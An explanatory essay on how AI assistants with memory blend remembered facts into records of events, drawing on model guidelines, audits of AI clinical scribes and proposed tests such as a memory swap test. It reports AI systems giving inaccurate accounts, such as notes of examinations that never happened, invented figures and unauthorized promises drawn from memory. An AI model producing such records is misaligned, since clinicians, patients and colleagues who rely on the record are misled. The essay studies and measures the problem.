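None of these experiments tested a mark that gives the origin of one sentence in a record. Readers can't tell from a general disclaimer which details may be wrong, whereas "no figure stated on the call" identifies the exact detail. In misinformation research, warnings about specific details have worked better than general ones, so specific marks may well work better than general disclaimers. Until someone tests this, it would be unwise to rely on readers noticing the marks, which is another reason to keep each sentence true without its mark.

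### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the October 2026 version, OpenAI writes that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Requests for call summaries often leave such gaps, because few users think to forbid figures from old chats. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the honesty requirement as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

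The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on memory and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes its rule that the model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". The model has to weigh the benefit of using the context against the risk that the information is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills stops to ask when a payee's bank details have changed.

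The section also requires the model to distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred. This would help with Omar's supposed task but not with the budget, because the user did mention €40,000 in May. A record must also distinguish what someone said at the event from what they said elsewhere.

The rule about audiences comes closer. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. A record that goes to the supplier should likewise leave out the spending limit. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. That criticism seems fair here, because nearly everyone would keep the pregnancy out of the draft, but many writers would think it helpful to include the spending limit.

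Mowshowitz also interprets the Spec to mean that the model should work context in silently or naturally where possible. This suits a restaurant recommendation or the layout of a record, but silently using a remembered fact in an account of a call blends memory into the record. Another part of the Spec supports more caution. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a requirement to follow the social and professional norms of the situation, with attention to people who use or rely on the result. For minutes, those norms include leaving out anything that didn't happen in the meeting.

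Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It asks Claude not to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis or misleading implication. This is relevant to a record that gives the supplier's outages three sentences because of Priya's distrust. The constitution also asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too freely, and to consider the purpose behind them. As Mowshowitz notes, it emphasises character more than rules, so a policy for call records follows from it only indirectly. Much blending is also accidental, and a model that has lost track of a source can mislead readers unintentionally.

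Both documents are compatible with a simple default. When a user asks for an account of an event, the account covers only the event, and anything from memory goes in a labelled note suitable for the intended readers. The user can ask for something else. The Model Spec already separates defaults that a user must lift explicitly from weaker ones that context can override. This default should be one of the explicit ones, because the context will nearly always make the remembered figure look useful.

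Neither document guarantees the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Comparing the record with the transcript is a better check than KIberblick's suggestion of asking the model why it personalised an answer, because models' explanations often omit what influenced them.

### When the user wants a briefing

Suppose the team has another call with the supplier next week, and one of them asks, "What do I need to know before we talk to them again?" This is a request for a *briefing*, a text that prepares someone to act, and the assistant should use its memory freely. A good answer might be:

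"Priya wants to keep to the budget. Finance provisionally budgeted €40,000 on 12 May, so it would help to check that this still holds. The migration has no owner yet. Omar ran the last one and may be worth asking. Priya has doubts about the supplier, so you may want to agree on your questions beforehand."

All three memories improve the briefing, though they would spoil the record. Without them, the user would have to search old chats for things the assistant already had. The Model Spec also asks models to carry preferences and corrections forward so that users don't have to repeat themselves. The briefing still gives the date of the budget figure so the user can judge whether it is current, but it doesn't need to give the source of every clause.

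The wording of a request often shows whether the user wants a record or a briefing. "What did we agree on 3 June?" calls for a record, and "Where are we with hosting?" calls for a briefing. "Summarise the call for me" is less clear, because someone who was on the call may mainly want to know what to do next and find a strict record unhelpful.

The choice of default depends on how costly each mistake is. Let p be the chance that the user wanted a briefing, a the cost of giving them a bare record instead, and b the cost of giving remembered content to someone who wanted a record. The record is the better default when

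p × a < (1 − p) × b

If an extra question causes the user one unit of trouble and a false figure causes twenty on average, the record is better unless p is above 20/21, or about 95%. These numbers are invented, and b may be small for private notes that nobody else will read. But omissions are also easier to fix than false statements. The user can ask for the missing background in a few seconds, whereas a false decision is hard to withdraw once the finance officer and the supplier have copies.

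The assistant can often meet both needs by writing the record first and then a short briefing under its own heading. If the record is going to other people, the two should be in separate files. If someone forwards the briefing under the title "Summary of the call of 3 June", everyone who receives it will take it for a record and read the advice to ask Omar as something the team discussed.

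## What audits of AI-written clinical notes show

Doctors' visit notes are a close real-life match for the record of 3 June. A visit note covers one encounter, much as a call summary covers one call. The patient usually has a long history in a *chart*, the electronic record of earlier notes, prescriptions and test results. Researchers have also counted the errors in AI-written notes.

Many clinics now use *ambient scribes*, products that listen to the conversation and draft a note for the clinician to check and sign. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how they work. Software first transcribes the conversation and tries to identify the speakers. A language model then writes the note from the transcript and some formatting instructions. The model doesn't have the audio, so if the software attributes a clinician's question to the patient, the note may present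 it as something the patient reported.

Many notes follow a format called SOAP. The *subjective* part covers what the patient reports, the *objective* part what the clinician observes or measures, the *assessment* what the clinician concludes, and the *plan* what happens next. A statement in the wrong part can mislead readers even if it is true, because they infer from the heading how the clinician came to know it.

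### A count of errors in three products

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. The consultations were 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. Scribe A produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

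First, Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to review. Then Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject a candidate if they could defend the note at all. A third model settled disagreements. 618 findings survived, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Several searches could find the same mistake, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

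A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the two clinicians also saw 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and judged all of them to be real. Either the models were too strict or the clinicians tended to accept anything that had been flagged. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, though they used none of its products in the study and have published their prompts.

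The study shows the scribes blending in material from the conversation, the note's template and the model's general knowledge. It could not show blending from stored memory because none of the three scribes had a patient record.

### Examinations that nobody carried out

The clearest cases come from telephone consultations. Scribes B and C wrote up examination findings for ten consultations in which, according to the transcript, no examination took place. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section that describes a rash. The description may well match what the patient said, but the note presents it as something a clinician saw. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of their other consultations were remote, so they can't calculate a rate from these ten cases.

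Scribes can similarly record counselling that did not happen. One clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and Scribe C recorded that the patient received this counselling during the consultation. A doctor who later reads the note might not explain the risks to a patient who still needs to know them.

Other errors in the census match the forms of blending in the hosting call.

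| What happened | What the note recorded | Form of blending |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's name was inaudible | "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand, as the name | Adding a fact |
| The patient said the pain "started yesterday" | A specific calendar date | Filling in a vague reference |
| The clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately took it back | The splint as applied | Overwriting |
| A grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother as having had it | Assigning to the wrong person |

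The date is the easiest of these to defend, because a scribe can work out "yesterday" from the date of the visit. But the scribes also invented dates that nobody could work out. For example, "last December" became December 2025, which contradicted the age the patient had given.

A patient record would have supplied names and might have prevented some of these errors. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates from the count, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%.

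Doctors have noticed similar problems. In the study *Ambient scribe in general practice*, almost all the family doctors using one of these tools said it didn't summarise the physical examination correctly. They also found that summaries tended to be worse for phone calls and follow-up consultations.

### How the review standard changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their count depended on the reviewer's instructions. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with the same evidence and settings. The new, lenient instruction was to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor.

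| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus the tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction had a much larger effect than changing the model. The lenient review accepted all the candidate errors that the strict panel accepted, plus others. There is no answer key to show which standard is right.

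Under the strict standard, the panel rarely upheld some kinds of error that resemble blending. In the full census, it upheld 32.2% of candidates about a wrong dose or measurement, but only 8.0% of those about history written up as an examination and 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities written as done or definite. A reviewer can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but deciding whether a note makes a plan sound too firm takes judgement. "The team confirmed the budget" similarly overstates Priya's "we keep to the budget", and a reviewer told to defend the record could easily let it pass.

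People can judge a note more leniently than software does. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study, by Bergman and colleagues, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. A hospital comparing two scribes should therefore use the same review method for both instead of comparing the vendors' own figures.

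### When a reasonable inference counts as support

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava et al., 2026) argues that strict reviewers count good medical reasoning as error, and it sorts the claims in a note into tiers. The paper comes from Augnito, a company that makes clinical documentation software.

| Tier | What the transcript contains | What the note says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
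| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Drug names | Glucophage | Metformin, the same drug | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Overreach | Nothing about bowel cancer | Family history of bowel cancer | Hallucinated |
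| 5. Contradiction | An allergy to penicillin only | Allergy to sulfonamides | Hallucinated |

Vachhani and colleagues used a language model to check AI-written notes from 100 consultations for hallucinations. When the model accepted only explicit statements as support, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it also accepted paraphrases and reasonable inferences, and could look up medical terms, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

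Part of the argument is clearly right. The literal judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Neither difference in wording changes what happened at the visit. The close match with the human annotators is weaker evidence because it compares averages, and two reviewers who each reject about a tenth of the claims may reject different ones.

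The problem is in tier 3, as the paper's sample consultation shows. A man describes burning stomach pain. The doctor presses on his abdomen, finds some tenderness, stops his ibuprofen and orders tests. The AI-written note includes "alert, in no acute distress" under "Objective". The more permissive judge accepts this as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs and no remark about how he looked. The judge also accepts a plan to consider referring him to a specialist if his symptoms persist. This would be sensible care, but the doctor never mentioned it.

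The note also makes the diagnosis firmer by listing peptic ulcer disease without the word "likely", which appears in the tier's example. The doctor had only ordered a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers.

The note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history. Pack-years are calculated as

pack-years = packs per day × years of smoking

The patient said he had smoked for about 15 years but didn't say how much, so the figure assumes one pack a day. As with Priya's budget, the AI made a vague statement specific by adding a plausible number.

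A claim can be medically reasonable and still misreport the visit. An inferred diagnosis can go in the assessment as a suggestion for the doctor to accept or reject. But readers will take an inference under "Objective" as something someone observed, and an inference in the plan as something the doctor decided. If reviewers accept "alert, in no acute distress" as a stock phrase, they could accept it in the note for a phone call, where nobody saw the patient.

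Clinicians report this kind of error in daily use. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used a commercial scribe. One said the tool wrote a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. Another said the tool presented the clinician's diagnosis "as if the patient said it". The distinction can also have legal consequences. According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis that the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes.

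### Facts that only the chart contains

An AI scribe that uses only the conversation leaves out a lot that clinicians want in the note. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the clinicians' notes for 3,000 primary-care visits in the United States. For each fact missing from a draft, a language model read the transcript and assigned a cause.

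| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share of missing facts |
|---|---|
| It was only in the chart | 32.9% |
| The clinician saw or measured it but never said it aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the model left it out | 14.9% |
| The speakers took it for granted or referred to it vaguely | 11.2% |
| Other causes, including lay wording and transcription errors | 9.0% |

The drafts contained about 46% of the facts in the clinicians' notes. If 54% were missing and 32.9% of those were only in the chart, then

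0.54 × 0.329 ≈ 0.18

so the chart was the only source for roughly 18% of everything in the clinicians' notes. This shows how much clinicians use the chart, but not that all of this material belongs in an account of the visit. The clinicians' notes included history from the chart, so a fact could count as missing even if it never came up. The shares are also approximate, because nobody checked the model's labels by hand.

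Hospitals already employ specialists who send doctors written questions about gaps in their notes. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Amazon, automated this in a loop called Draft, Ask, Update:

1. A model drafts the note from the transcript.
2. It asks the clinician one question of at most 20 words about the most important gap, or stops if it finds none.
3. The clinician answers in at most five words, and the model adds only the new information.

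The last two steps can repeat up to five times. The questions are for the roughly 47% of missing facts that a clinician could supply from the visit, such as an examination finding that nobody said aloud. Facts that are only in the chart need another solution.

A typical question is "What was heard on lung auscultation?", meaning through the stethoscope. This differs from looking up the May budget because the examination took place at the visit and the answer comes from the person who did it.

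So far, asking the clinician questions has improved real notes only slightly. With up to five questions, the share of facts included rose from 46.9% to 48.8%, even though the clinician was played by a model that could read the finished note. The gain was larger, from 67.7% to 74.0%, on simulated consultations that the researchers had deliberately made vague.

Asking questions can also make the result worse, as it did in about 9% of the 21,309 rounds of questions about notes and billing codes that Cohen and colleagues analysed. Most often in these harmful rounds, the model asked about something already settled, learned nothing new and rewrote the text anyway. In 32% of them, the answer added a detail, such as a dose, that the source didn't document. A system should therefore leave the draft unchanged when the answer adds nothing.

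### Scribes that read the chart

Some AI scribes also use the patient's chart. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe one at their hospital in Amsterdam, made by Epic, which makes hospital record systems. If someone says "diuretic" during a visit, the scribe can match the word to the prescription in the chart, furosemide 20 mg once daily. They consider this a major advantage because cardiologists depend on medication lists and test results that nobody reads aloud.

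Matching "diuretic" to "furosemide 20 mg" is the same step as matching "the budget" to €40,000. The chart is useful here because the next doctor needs the dose. But the chart records what a doctor prescribed, and the patient may have stopped taking the drug or changed the dose. If the note says "takes furosemide 20 mg once daily", a reader will assume that someone checked whether the patient still takes that dose.

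Meijer and de Jong report their experience and give no error counts. They found that notes improved with more context from the chart, but that every line needed reading. One draft included advice to continue chemotherapy, although the patient had only described their cancer history to the cardiologist.

One study found hints that old information gets into drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts from two scribes with the clinicians' final versions of 200 notes. Some clinicians had deleted symptoms that had no support in the visit and seemed to come from earlier context. The researchers don't report how often this happened, and they didn't have the recordings to confirm where the symptoms came from. They also note that most ambient scribes don't directly access the chart. In the study's interviews, two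 clinicians were unsure what the tool included beyond the conversation, while several others wanted it to read the chart.

The census doesn't show what the error rate would be for a scribe with chart access. The chart would probably prevent some invented names, but it would also supply old doses and diagnoses that the scribe could present as current. An audit could measure the chart's effect by having the same scribe write up the same visits with and without it.

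### Text carried forward from earlier notes

Clinicians copied text from one note to the next long before AI scribes existed. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Wrenn and colleagues that put duplication across successive hospital notes at 54% to 78%. Copying can be harmless, but it can put an old finding under a new date, much as some memory software gives an unchanged entry a new timestamp.

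With AI scribes, one model's note can become source material for the next. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested the effect of this on records of 300 hospital admissions from before AI documentation. They added text to each record and had a model summarise the hospital stay. Adding AI-written summaries of earlier notes made the model's summary worse than adding the same amount of copied human text. When the added text made up half the record, the accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied text. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between runs. Having an AI reword the copied notes made no difference, so the damage came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

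In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues planted diagnoses. They prepared two versions of each record that differed only in one added diagnosis, which the text described as possible but unconfirmed. Let m be 1 if the model's summary mentions the diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't. The rate at which diagnoses spread is then the average over all admissions of

m(record with the diagnosis) × [1 − m(record without it)]

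The rate counts only diagnoses that appear in the summary because someone planted them. For the main model, it was 24.6% for diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% for those that rarely do. Across five other models, it ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard quality scores did not detect the problem.

The summaries nearly always kept the planted diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed, but the experiment covered only one round of rewriting. Even a diagnosis listed as possible can affect treatment. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and the clinician thought that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

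### Earlier visits as qualified context

*A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) restricts how its model uses a patient's history. The model may use earlier encounters only as supporting context, and it must qualify every reference to the past. It may not infer findings absent from the record or guess when a patient started a medication. It must base the assessment on the current encounter.

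The system, MedNotes, writes artificial notes from coded data such as diagnoses and prescriptions, so it isn't a scribe. The study didn't test the rule by itself, but it did test which earlier encounters to include. In a pilot with 30 patients, 26 of 30 notes passed the system's checks when the model received the two most recent encounters, compared with 18 of 30 when it received the two most similar ones. Average factual accuracy fell from 98.3% to 85.7%. The pilot was small and doesn't establish the cause, but a model may be more likely to confuse two visits when they are alike. Similarity search has the same weakness in the hosting example.

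Including more history didn't help much either. In a test of an earlier version, including five past encounters instead of none made the notes only slightly more complete, and the model seemed to carry more old information forward.

Under this rule, the cardiology patient's note would read something like, "The patient said she still takes her diuretic. The chart lists furosemide 20 mg once daily; the dose did not come up at this visit." The next doctor has the dose and can see that someone still needs to confirm it with the patient.

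## Testing whether memory changed the record

The comparison suggested for clinical scribes, with and without the chart, works for any assistant with memory. It measures whether memory changed the record, which the usual scores for summaries leave out.

### What a faithfulness score leaves out

A *faithfulness* score is the share of a text's claims that its sources support. To score a call record, a judge (usually another language model) splits the record into claims and checks each one against the transcript. The judge should reject "the team confirmed €40,000" because nobody gave a figure on the call. It would reject an invented €62,000 for the same reason, so the score doesn't show whether an error came from memory.

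If the judge also accepts old conversations as sources, it misses the error altogether. Tests of memory systems often work this way. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) counts an answer about a LoCoMo dialogue as fully grounded if the source evidence supports every claim that a judge can check. Since the May chat is part of the hosting project's history, €40,000 would count as grounded. The measure also favours short answers. 82.3% of SimpleMem's answers were fully grounded, compared with 62.2% of NEMORI's, but NEMORI's answers contained about twice as many claims, so each answer had more chances to fail.

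Support checks can also miss an unsupported claim. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested models that answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. They replaced a value in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked again. If a model still gave the original value, that value must have come from its training. Across six open models, this happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. Standard support checkers did no better than chance at telling these claims from the ones based on the passages. For one model, they gave the claims from training a higher average score (0.329 against 0.214), although none of the cited passages contained the value. The checkers were fairly small, and a stronger judge might do better.

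A faithfulness score also can't detect a change of emphasis, because every sentence may still be accurate.

The *blending rate* is a more specific measure:

blending rate = claims presented as event facts that memory supports and the event evidence does not ÷ all claims presented as event facts

If a record contains 20 claims about a call and the transcript supports 17, its faithfulness score is 85%. If memory supports two of the other three, the blending rate is 2/20, or 10%. The remaining claim probably came from a guess or general knowledge. Claims in a labelled note don't count, because the note doesn't present them as part of the call.

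"Supports" has to refer to the added detail rather than the whole claim. No memory entry states that the team confirmed €40,000 on 3 June, but one contains the figure. "Omar will own the migration" is harder to classify, because the entry says only that he ran the last one. The rate also doesn't show that memory caused the matches. A model might have guessed €40,000 without memory, since it is a round and plausible sum.

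### The swap test

The *swap test* is an experiment that separates guessing from memory. The tester changes only the memory, keeping the transcript, instructions and model the same. Suppose a model writes up the call of 3 June 100 times each with its real memory, with no memory, and with an altered memory that gives the budget as €55,000. The results below are invented.

| Memory | Records with €40,000 | Records with €55,000 | Another figure | No figure |
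|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (€40,000) | 34 | 0 | 3 | 63 |
| None | 4 | 1 | 3 | 92 |
| Altered (€55,000) | 4 | 31 | 3 | 62 |

Without memory, the model guessed €40,000 in 4% of records. The effect of the real memory is therefore

34% − 4% = 30 percentage points

The figure in the record follows the figure in memory. With the altered memory, €40,000 falls back to 4% of records, while €55,000 rises from 1% to 31%, again by 30 points. This rules out the explanation that having any notes about the project in the prompt makes the model write more specific records, and so guess more often. If that were the cause, €40,000 would be just as common with the altered memory as with the real one.

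Chance also plays a part. For two shares p₁ and p₀, each from n records, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here it is about 10 points, so the true effect for this call is probably between 20 and 40 points.

The swap test also covers Omar's supposed task. If Lena ran the last migration in the altered memory, and the record now lists her as the owner, the tester doesn't have to decide whether the original entry "supported" Omar's task.

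A hundred records of one call show only how the model handles that call. A general test needs many calls, with several records of each. The margin of error should be calculated across calls, because records of the same call tend to resemble each other.

### What paired runs have found

*MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with and without memories, using only accurate memories relevant to the task. Accuracy fell from 96.0% without memory to 77.3% with it. Of the answers that were right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these wrong answers followed the memory. A test of event records should therefore include true memories, such as the €40,000 figure, as well as false or outdated ones.

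In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether office assistants make more unsafe replies as their memory grows, for example by leaking private details or making unauthorized promises. On a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, unsafe replies accumulated both with and without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. Anyone who only compared earlier replies with later ones would have attributed this effect to memory.

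To avoid the problem, they froze the memory at different points and sent the same 40 test emails to each frozen copy. They counted an unsafe reply as memory-induced only if it met three conditions:

1. A judge found the reply with memory unsafe.
2. The judge found the matching reply without memory safe.
3. The unsafe content could be traced to the retrieved memories.

In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar, the memory designs that searched most widely reached memory-induced rates of about 30% to 50%. The rate for a short-term memory often stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates apply to the test emails and don't estimate how often the problem occurs in everyday use.

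One of their examples resembles the hosting budget. Two emails listed severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees, and the memory software summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

A single pair of runs, one with memory and one without, can mislead because a model may guess the same figure regardless of what is in its memory. If it guesses that figure in a share g of its records, the figure will appear only in the memory run in g × (1 − g) of pairs. When g is 4%, this happens in almost 4% of pairs, and the third condition won't exclude the guess if it happens to match a stored entry. Repeating each condition and subtracting the figure's rate without memory from its rate with memory avoids this problem.

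### Judges that see the memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also had a person check 855 pairs of replies. The judge found all 81 memory-induced violations that the person identified, but flagged another 80 that the person rejected. In this sample, the judge therefore reported about twice as many violations as the person did.

Comparing with memory-free replies didn't cancel out these errors. Based on the study's counts, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe replies written without memory but 16.5% of those written with it. In one case, it objected that a reply mentioned a patient called Thomas Davis, whose name appeared only in the retrieved memories. In a swap test, such false alarms would look like an effect of memory.

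The judge should compare the record with the transcript without seeing the memories or knowing which condition produced the record. A second check can then compare any unsupported claims with the memories. *ConMem* (2026) makes a different distinction, between whether memory changed a reply and whether the reply is good, because two runs can differ in quality by chance.

Ordinary software can do much of the checking for a planted figure by searching for "40,000" and variants such as "40k". But a search can't tell a blended sentence from a labelled note that gives the same figure. Changes in wording are even harder to check. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of errors in dialogue summaries, all the model judges struggled to detect changed meaning, as when "we keep to the budget" becomes "the team confirmed the budget". People should therefore check a sample of records from every condition.

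The tester also has to decide beforehand which inferences count as supported, because the review standard can change the error rate considerably, as the audit of clinical scribes showed. The rule for marking inferences would work here too, so the tester would count an inference as supported only if it couldn't be false when the transcript is complete and accurate.

### Planting memories close to the event

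An unrelated memory, such as one about the user's holiday, would make the test too easy, since PersistBench and OP-Bench both found that models misuse closely related memories more. The best planted memory fills a gap in the transcript, such as a figure of €40,000 when the transcript mentions only "the budget". People with similar names are also useful. The registrar data that Al-Tawaha and colleagues created includes Michael Johnson and Michelle Johnston, and two international students called James Wong and James Wang.

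*ConsistencyGate* (2026), a study of how false memories get into assistants, creates altered memories by having a model change exactly one concrete detail, such as a name, date or number, to something plausible but wrong, while keeping the sentence structure the same. Changing "€40,000" to "€55,000" fits this method, but rewriting the whole entry would make it unclear which change had affected the record.

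Larger changes can make a model more likely to ignore the altered text. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates in the retrieved passages by 2 to 5 years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept the original date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved the dates by 120 to 200 years. A model might similarly leave a hosting budget of €4 million out of the record because it looks wrong, and the tester would then underestimate the effect of ordinary memories.

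Testers have to change every copy of the detail. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, and this omission roughly doubled the rates they measured. In the hosting example, €40,000 might also appear in a chat title, a project summary or an old record.

Some models flag the change. In 25.7% of the cases Abbas and colleagues recorded, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reported the false value, gave the one it had learned and disputed the source. A record that reads "no figure was given on the call; an earlier chat mentions €55,000" contains the planted figure, but the tester should not count it as blended for that reason alone.

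Changing a memory entry can also change which entries the search returns. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) found that this "retrieval drift" distorted comparisons between edited memories. With the retrieved set fixed, examples without an edited entry gave identical results. A thorough test would include one run with the set fixed, to show how the model uses the entries it receives, and another with the search running freely, to test the whole product.

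### Omissions and changes of emphasis

Memory can also remove information from a record. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested this with 100 everyday questions on topics like health, money and safety, each with a list of two or three facts the user needed to know. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to memory raised the share of answers missing at least one of these facts from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Across the five models tested, 78% to 96% of the answers with such gaps gave no sign that anything was missing. A faithfulness check would pass these answers, because every sentence in an answer can be true even if the answer omits a warning.

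Several features of Cahyono's design would suit a test of event records. Cahyono added three irrelevant lines to some memories to check whether extra length alone had an effect. Each model answered every question twice in the main conditions, and Cahyono calculated the margins of error across questions. A fact counted as missing only if two judges, who didn't know the condition, both marked it absent. The judges agreed on 82% of the facts.

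For the call of 3 June, the list of necessary points would include Lena's remark that someone needed to own the migration. If the assistant leaves this remark out of the record more often when it has a memory of Omar running the last migration than when it doesn't, memory has caused an omission.

To test emphasis, the tester could measure what share of the words in each record deals with outages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the share is 25% when memory includes Priya's distrust of the supplier, 10% with no memory, and 9% when memory is altered to show that she trusts the supplier. The memory of her distrust has then raised the share by 15 points compared with no memory, even if every sentence is accurate.

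This works only if the tester knows what to measure. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tried a more general approach. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 personal details about one fictional user and had it carry out routine writing tasks from CIMemories. They then trained a small model to guess from the resulting text whether each detail had been in the prompt. For comparison, another model simply looked for explicit mentions. The measure was

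advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

Random guessing would score an advantage of 0. The trained model scored 0.319 and the reader 0.058. Part of the trained model's lead came from guessing "present" more often. When Fairoze and colleagues held it to the reader's low rate of false alarms, it detected 14.0% of the details, compared with the reader's 8.2%. The trained model could still sometimes detect a memory that the text never discussed.

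The same method could test event records. A tester would train a classifier on records written with and without Priya's distrust stored in memory, then try it on records of new calls. If the classifier beat chance, memory would have left some trace, though perhaps a harmless one, such as slightly longer sentences. If it didn't, a better classifier might still find one. The study covered only one model and one user profile, so we can infer little from its numbers about how strong such traces would be in call records.

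### A model that ignores all memory

A model that never uses its memory would get a perfect result on the swap test, because changing the memory would not change its record. So would a model that wrote only "a call took place on 3 June." Testers therefore also need to measure how many of the necessary points the record covers and how well the model does on tasks that need memory, such as the briefing before the next supplier call. The scores below are invented.

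| Model | Effect of memory on the record | Necessary points covered | Useful memories in the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all memory | 0 points | 90% | 0% |
| Uses memory everywhere | 30 points | 90% | 90% |
| Writes one vague sentence | 0 points | 10% | 0% |
| Uses memory only in the briefing | 0 points | 90% | 90% |

Ignoring memory is right for a tool that only writes records, but it would make the memory feature pointless in a general assistant. Only the last column shows the difference.

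Existing scores could help with that column. The score in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) rewards a model for using memories that are still valid and penalises it for using obsolete ones. That suits a briefing, where an out-of-date budget would do harm, but it doesn't suit the record.

Asking a model direct questions is a poor way to predict how it will use memory when it writes. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026), in *MemUse*, had 40 people talk to an AI diary companion over four months, in 1,872 sessions. They found 72 moments when a user referred to something from an earlier session or tested the companion's memory, and wrote 316 questions about the facts involved. With all earlier turns in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, but its natural replies mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts. For example, when one user planned to relax with the music the companion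 had recommended, the model wished them calm and comfort without naming any of the artists, though it listed them when asked directly.

The 7.9% is low partly because a good reply wouldn't mention every relevant fact. But only 22.2% of the replies showed that the model remembered the topic at all. Newer models did better on this measure, with GPT-5.5 reaching 53.4% when it had only a summary of earlier sessions.

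These results don't mean that blending is rare, because the model can reply sympathetically in a diary chat without stating any facts, whereas a record of the hosting call has to mention the budget. The gap shows that a test of event records has to make the model write them. A model might correctly answer "no" to "Did anyone give a figure on the call?" but still put €40,000 in the record.

The diary replies also show why the no-memory condition is necessary. The model made up details of the earlier conversation in 23.6% of the 72 replies. Some of these details could match a stored fact by chance, and only a comparison with no-memory runs would show how often.

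### Where the figure got in

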